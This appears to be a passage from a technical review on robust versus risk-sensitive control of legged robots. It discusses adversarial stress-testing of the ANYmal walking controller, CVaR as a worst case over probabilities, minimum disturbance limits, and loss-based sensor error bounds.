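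The finished controller is also fast because it needs only one pass through the student network per action. It acts every 20 milliseconds, whereas Cao and Bansal's safety filter needed about 40 milliseconds per step on their hardware.

Miki and colleagues report no falls in any of their field deployments. ANYmal completed a 2.2 km mountain hike in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes a hiking planner suggests for people, and stopped only for a detached shoe and new batteries. In the Subterranean Challenge, the four robots covered more than 1,700 m. If falls occur independently at a constant rate, covering that distance without a fall puts the rate below about one every 570 m, with 95% confidence. The record is impressive for a walking robot, but it provides little evidence about rarer falls.

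The controller also learned some caution without an explicit risk estimate. It reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm but hesitated at steps higher than 32 cm, which Miki and colleagues attribute to the high penalty for attempting such steps in training. A decoder converts the network's internal state back into terrain heights, so engineers can inspect the controller's estimate of the ground. When ANYmal stepped on a foam block that looked solid, the estimated height dropped after contact. These estimates can help explain a stumble but don't give its probability.

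Miki and colleagues also describe a danger that the controller doesn't handle. At the edge of a cliff, the sensors can't detect the ground below, so the policy acts as if the surface continues and the robot might step off. They suggest estimating uncertainty explicitly, so that the robot could probe the ground with a foot when uncertainty is high.

Robustness can also reduce performance. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that domain randomisation gives up some optimality and produces conservative policies, and that planning for the worst disturbance can also be conservative. Adversarial training can still be worth this loss. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), the success rate of a two-legged robot's controller trained without an adversary fell to 12% under the strongest random changes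 to its speed commands. *Keep on Going* (2025) applies adversarial training to the Unitree G1 humanoid.

### A search for ways to make ANYmal fall

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested whether robust walking controllers have weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. (Their work is separate from the Aliengo study by Shi, Bai and colleagues.) They trained a second network, the adversary, to find sequences of disturbances that make the robot fall. They limited the size and rate of change of the disturbances, because an impossible push would reveal nothing useful.

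They began with a simple controller that walks without cameras, and commanded a simulated ANYmal to walk at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground. Four standard tests pushed its body with up to 100 newtons in each horizontal direction:

- a constant push of random strength and direction
- random pushes that changed every two seconds
- pushes of maximum strength whose direction changed every two seconds
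- a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, but the learned adversary, with the same force limits, made the robot fall every time.

Both results can be correct. A thousand trials without a fall suggest that random pushes of this kind rarely topple the robot, while the adversary's success shows that some sequences of pushes within the same limits reliably topple it. Estimating the probability of a fall in the field requires knowing how often such sequences occur there.

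Shi and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to make the simple controller fall. Each had five minutes to push the simulated robot and change its sideways and turning commands with joysticks. Only three succeeded, and their attacks took between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. An adversary with similarly limited information and reaction speed took 1.4 seconds. A controller that survives manual testing by experts may therefore have serious weaknesses.

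The robot was much harder to topple with the competition controller. The adversary could change the speed commands, add errors to the robot's estimate of its own orientation, and apply forces of up to 15 newtons to its feet. Within the chosen limits, no single type of disturbance could topple the robot, but every combination of two could.

For the comparison with a real ANYmal, the team used only commands and orientation errors because they couldn't reproduce the forces accurately. Both in simulation and on the real robot, the attack worked with orientation errors of up to 3° but not when they scaled the errors down to 2°. They stopped the test on the real robot just before the fall to prevent damage.

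Errors of this size are realistic. When ANYmal walked on flat ground indoors, its orientation estimate was sometimes off by almost 3°, and such errors tend to grow on uneven or slippery ground. Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of such failures in operation is not negligible. However, the adversary chose the order and timing of the errors and commands to topple the robot, and real errors aren't arranged this way. Harmful sequences are probably rare, given the controller's field record.

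The same approach also toppled a simulated robot with a conventional controller that plans its movements using a physical model, so the weakness wasn't specific to neural networks.

### Retraining against the adversary

Shi and colleagues then trained the competition controller further, giving each simulated run a 5% chance of including the adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept this chance low because too many attacks can make a policy overcautious, as excessive safety margins also do.

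A newly trained adversary could no longer make the robot fall, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The real ANYmal also withstood the new attacks while an operator pushed it. Retraining barely affected normal walking. Across four types of simulated terrain, the average error in following the speed command changed by −0.006 to +0.008 metres per second.

Weaknesses may remain even though the second search failed. In a simpler experiment, the first adversary could push the robot only to one side. After retraining, a new adversary with more freedom toppled the robot by pushing it to the other side. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find every weakness. They also didn't alter the competition controller's 208 terrain-height readings, which they think are probably vulnerable too.

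In a separate test of domain randomisation, a similar controller trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood larger pushes than one trained without them, but a learned adversary still made it fall. Random training may hardly ever produce a harmful sequence, because that requires many disturbances in the right order.

### CVaR as a worst case over probabilities

Average performance and worst-case performance may seem to be unrelated goals, but CVaR connects them. One can calculate it by letting an imaginary opponent change the probabilities within a limit:

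CVaR at level α = the lowest E_q[Z] over all q with q(ω) ≤ p(ω)/α for every outcome ω

Here Z is the return, p(ω) is the probability of outcome ω in the model, and q is any set of probabilities that adds up to 1. The opponent can multiply an outcome's probability by at most 1/α and must take the extra probability from other outcomes. At α = 1 the opponent can't change anything, so the result is the ordinary mean.

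If a failure has probability p = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the opponent can raise that probability to 0.5. With a return of −1 for failure and 0 otherwise, CVaR is −min(1, p/α) = −0.5. On the warehouse ramp, the opponent raises the chance of a slip from 5% to 50%, which lowers the average return from −13 to −40, the CVaR.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues proved a version for sequences of decisions in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). The opponent can change the probabilities at every step, but the product of the factors it multiplies them by must not exceed 1/α along any course of events.

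In the example of an accident that requires two events in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, an opponent at α = 0.1 can multiply probabilities by a total factor of 10. Using the whole factor on the first event makes it certain but leaves the second at 0.1, so the probability of the accident rises from 0.01 to 0.1. This gives the whole-course CVaR of −0.1. An opponent with a new factor of 10 at each step could make both events certain, which gives the step-by-step value of −1.

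Robust training over a set of models encodes an attitude to risk, although designers usually don't state it. Suppose a designer believes that the robot slips on 5% of ramp trips but evaluates the ramp as if the rate could be as high as 50%. This gives the same result as CVaR at α = 0.1. With an upper limit of 20%, the equivalent level is α = 0.25.

This is true of many other risk measures. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* that a measure always equals a worst case over some set of probabilities if it has four of the properties that Majumdar and Pavone list: monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity.

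Domain randomisation optimises an average, so it is risk-neutral across the conditions in the simulator. But designers can still add caution through the conditions they choose. Miki and colleagues made the height map almost useless in 10% of training runs. If this happens on 1% of real walks, training gives it ten times its real weight. The opponent in CVaR at α = 0.1 could apply the same factor, but to whichever outcomes turned out worst, whereas the designers had to choose what to overweight in advance.

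### Where the equivalence stops

CVaR can't account for an outcome that has zero probability in the model. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, point out that the opponent multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor, so a probability of zero stays zero. If the model of the warehouse doesn't include a collapsing ramp, no value of α will protect the robot from one. A designer who trains for robustness can add a collapsing ramp to the simulator without knowing its probability.

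Standard robust models also correspond to step-by-step CVaR, which tends to exaggerate risk, rather than the whole-course CVaR that most people want to report. Grand-Clément shows that whole-course CVaR requires an opponent whose options depend on the whole history and link the probabilities in different states. Standard models are easier to solve because the opponent chooses separately in each state.

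The adversary in the ANYmal study differs from both because its limits restrict the size of a disturbance, not its probability. One can't match an orientation error of 3° to a value of α without knowing how often the harmful sequences occur.

An adversary can also lower a robot's return without making it fall. Shi and colleagues trained one to minimise the robot's ordinary reward, and it didn't learn to cause falls. They explain that this goal favours poor speed tracking and high motor effort. A policy trained only against such an adversary might get little practice at staying upright.

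Writing CVaR as a worst case doesn't make it easy to find the best policy. Godbout and Durand discuss a 2023 counterexample in which Chow and colleagues' algorithm returns a suboptimal policy. They also prove that, for some problems, no single policy that tracks its remaining risk level is optimal for every starting level. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest.

Planning against the opponent can also cause unnecessary caution after a lucky outcome. In an example from *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (2021), the opponent raises the probability of a bad transition from 0.1 to 1. The good state then has no weight in the calculation, but the real system still reaches it 90% of the time. Chow and colleagues' method keeps planning for the worst case there. The 2021 paper's method maximises the ordinary average in such states, which improves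 average performance without making CVaR worse.

### The smallest disturbance that causes a fall

Testing a robust controller can produce a number that people understand, even if the controller does not output a risk estimate. Shi and colleagues gradually lowered the limit on how hard an adversary could push until a controller no longer fell, and recorded the smallest limit at which it still fell on each type of terrain. The controller trained without random pushes did worst, the one trained with them did better, and the one with further adversarial training did best.

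This limit has a physical unit, such as newtons or degrees, so an engineer can compare it with field measurements. Another team can also repeat the test. But the limit is only the smallest harmful disturbance found so far, and a better search might find a smaller one. For the competition controller, the 2° result came from scaling down an attack designed for 3°, so a different sequence might have succeeded at 2°.

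The limit also gives no probability of a fall and no warning during operation. ANYmal can't raise an alarm when its orientation error reaches 3° because the error is unknown. If the error were known, the robot could correct its orientation estimate.

### Error limits from a tolerated loss

A single error limit for all sensors can be misleading, because some readings matter much more than others. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) show this in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Adding a constant error of 0.3 to its height reading reduced its average total reward from 3,548 to 1,501, while the same error in its body angle reduced it only to 3,469.

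Chen and colleagues therefore start from a tolerated loss of return, β, and calculate how large the errors may be. The result is an uncertainty set with a separate limit for each reading, which changes with the robot's situation. For reading i in state s, the limit is

rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|) / Mᵢ(s)

The slope gᵢ measures how quickly the expected result changes with a small error in the reading. Mᵢ measures how strongly larger errors affect the result and the policy's actions. The constant κ is the same for all readings and states, and it increases with the tolerance β.

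For example, suppose κ is 0.5. The allowed error is 0.2 for a reading with a slope of 0.1 and an M of 2, but only 0.02 for a reading with a slope of 0.3 and an M of 10. An engineer can use these limits to see which sensor needs to be more accurate and in which situations.

The formula relies on approximations, so Chen and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots with four training methods and four tolerances, for 48 settings. They attacked each policy in four ways and recorded the largest loss. This loss stayed within the tolerance in 77% of settings and within 1.25 times the tolerance in 85%. In the other seven settings, it was 1.5 to 3.2 times the tolerance. The three largest losses, of 106 to 128, all occurred at a tolerance of 40.

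The tolerance was still far more informative than a fixed error limit. On a simulated running robot, the same limit of 0.1 for every reading caused losses between 1.4 and 253.5, depending on how the policy was trained. With the new sets and a tolerance of 10, the largest loss was 5.8.

However, a robot can still be unsafe when the loss is within the tolerance. The return uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 300 steps ahead has about 5% of its full weight. With a tolerance of 40, one attack on a Hopper policy reduced the discounted return by 29.7, or 12%, but the policy's total reward fell by 63%, from 3,203 to 1,198, probably because the robot often fell partway through the run. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that discounting gives too little weight to later rewards and suggest using the average reward per step instead.

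The method has also not yet been tested on a real robot, and Chen and colleagues used it only to evaluate policies, not to train them. Its tolerance describes how much an error can reduce performance, but not how likely the error is.

### Choosing between robust training and a risk estimate

Which approach is practical often depends on the available data. Robust training requires a realistic simulator and plausible limits on disturbances, while estimating a probability of failure requires information about how often different conditions occur in operation. For walking robots, there are useful simulators but few recorded falls, which favours robust training. BCOOLER had plenty of plant data but no accurate simulator, and intensive care has only patient records. Robust methods can also use such records, but they must first estimate a range of probabilities, as the shields with intervals do.

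Robust training requires most of its computation before deployment. Ensembles and filters that check each action add computation while the robot is running, but a risk estimate doesn't always. The ANYmal controller with a risk parameter, for instance, doesn't need its critic after training.

Robust training and explicit risk estimation can both make a robot too cautious. An operator can adjust a risk parameter to suit each task, but a robustly trained policy usually needs retraining to change how cautious it is. This matters if the same robot has to inspect a fragile laboratory and search a collapsed building.

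It is unclear which approach makes a walking robot safer. Shi and colleagues did not attack a distributional controller, and Schneider and colleagues did not compare their distributional controller with an adversarially trained one. The Aliengo study compared its cautious policy with domain randomisation but not with adversarial training.

Robust training can help with unforeseen hazards if they resemble the disturbances in training. Miki and colleagues covered ANYmal's sensors completely, and it still climbed up and down two steps, because its training had included height maps with no useful information. On a slippery platform, it detected the low friction and took faster steps. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, by contrast, the ensemble's disagreement gave no warning. At a cliff edge, however, a controller that estimated its uncertainty about the ground could stop, while the robust policy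 might walk on.

An auditor can run an adversarial search without knowing how the controller was trained. The results are also easy to interpret, because a fall in the simulator is a specific failure that engineers can replay and try on the real robot. But an insurer or regulator who wants to know how many falls to expect per thousand hours needs a probability, and has to check it against operating records.

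An auditor could also use an adversary to test a risk estimate, such as a controller's prediction of its own probability of falling. The prediction may rightly be low at the start of an attack, since such sequences are rare, but it should rise as the robot loses its balance. If it stays low until the robot is on the ground, it is useless as a warning for that kind of fall, even if it is accurate on ordinary walks.
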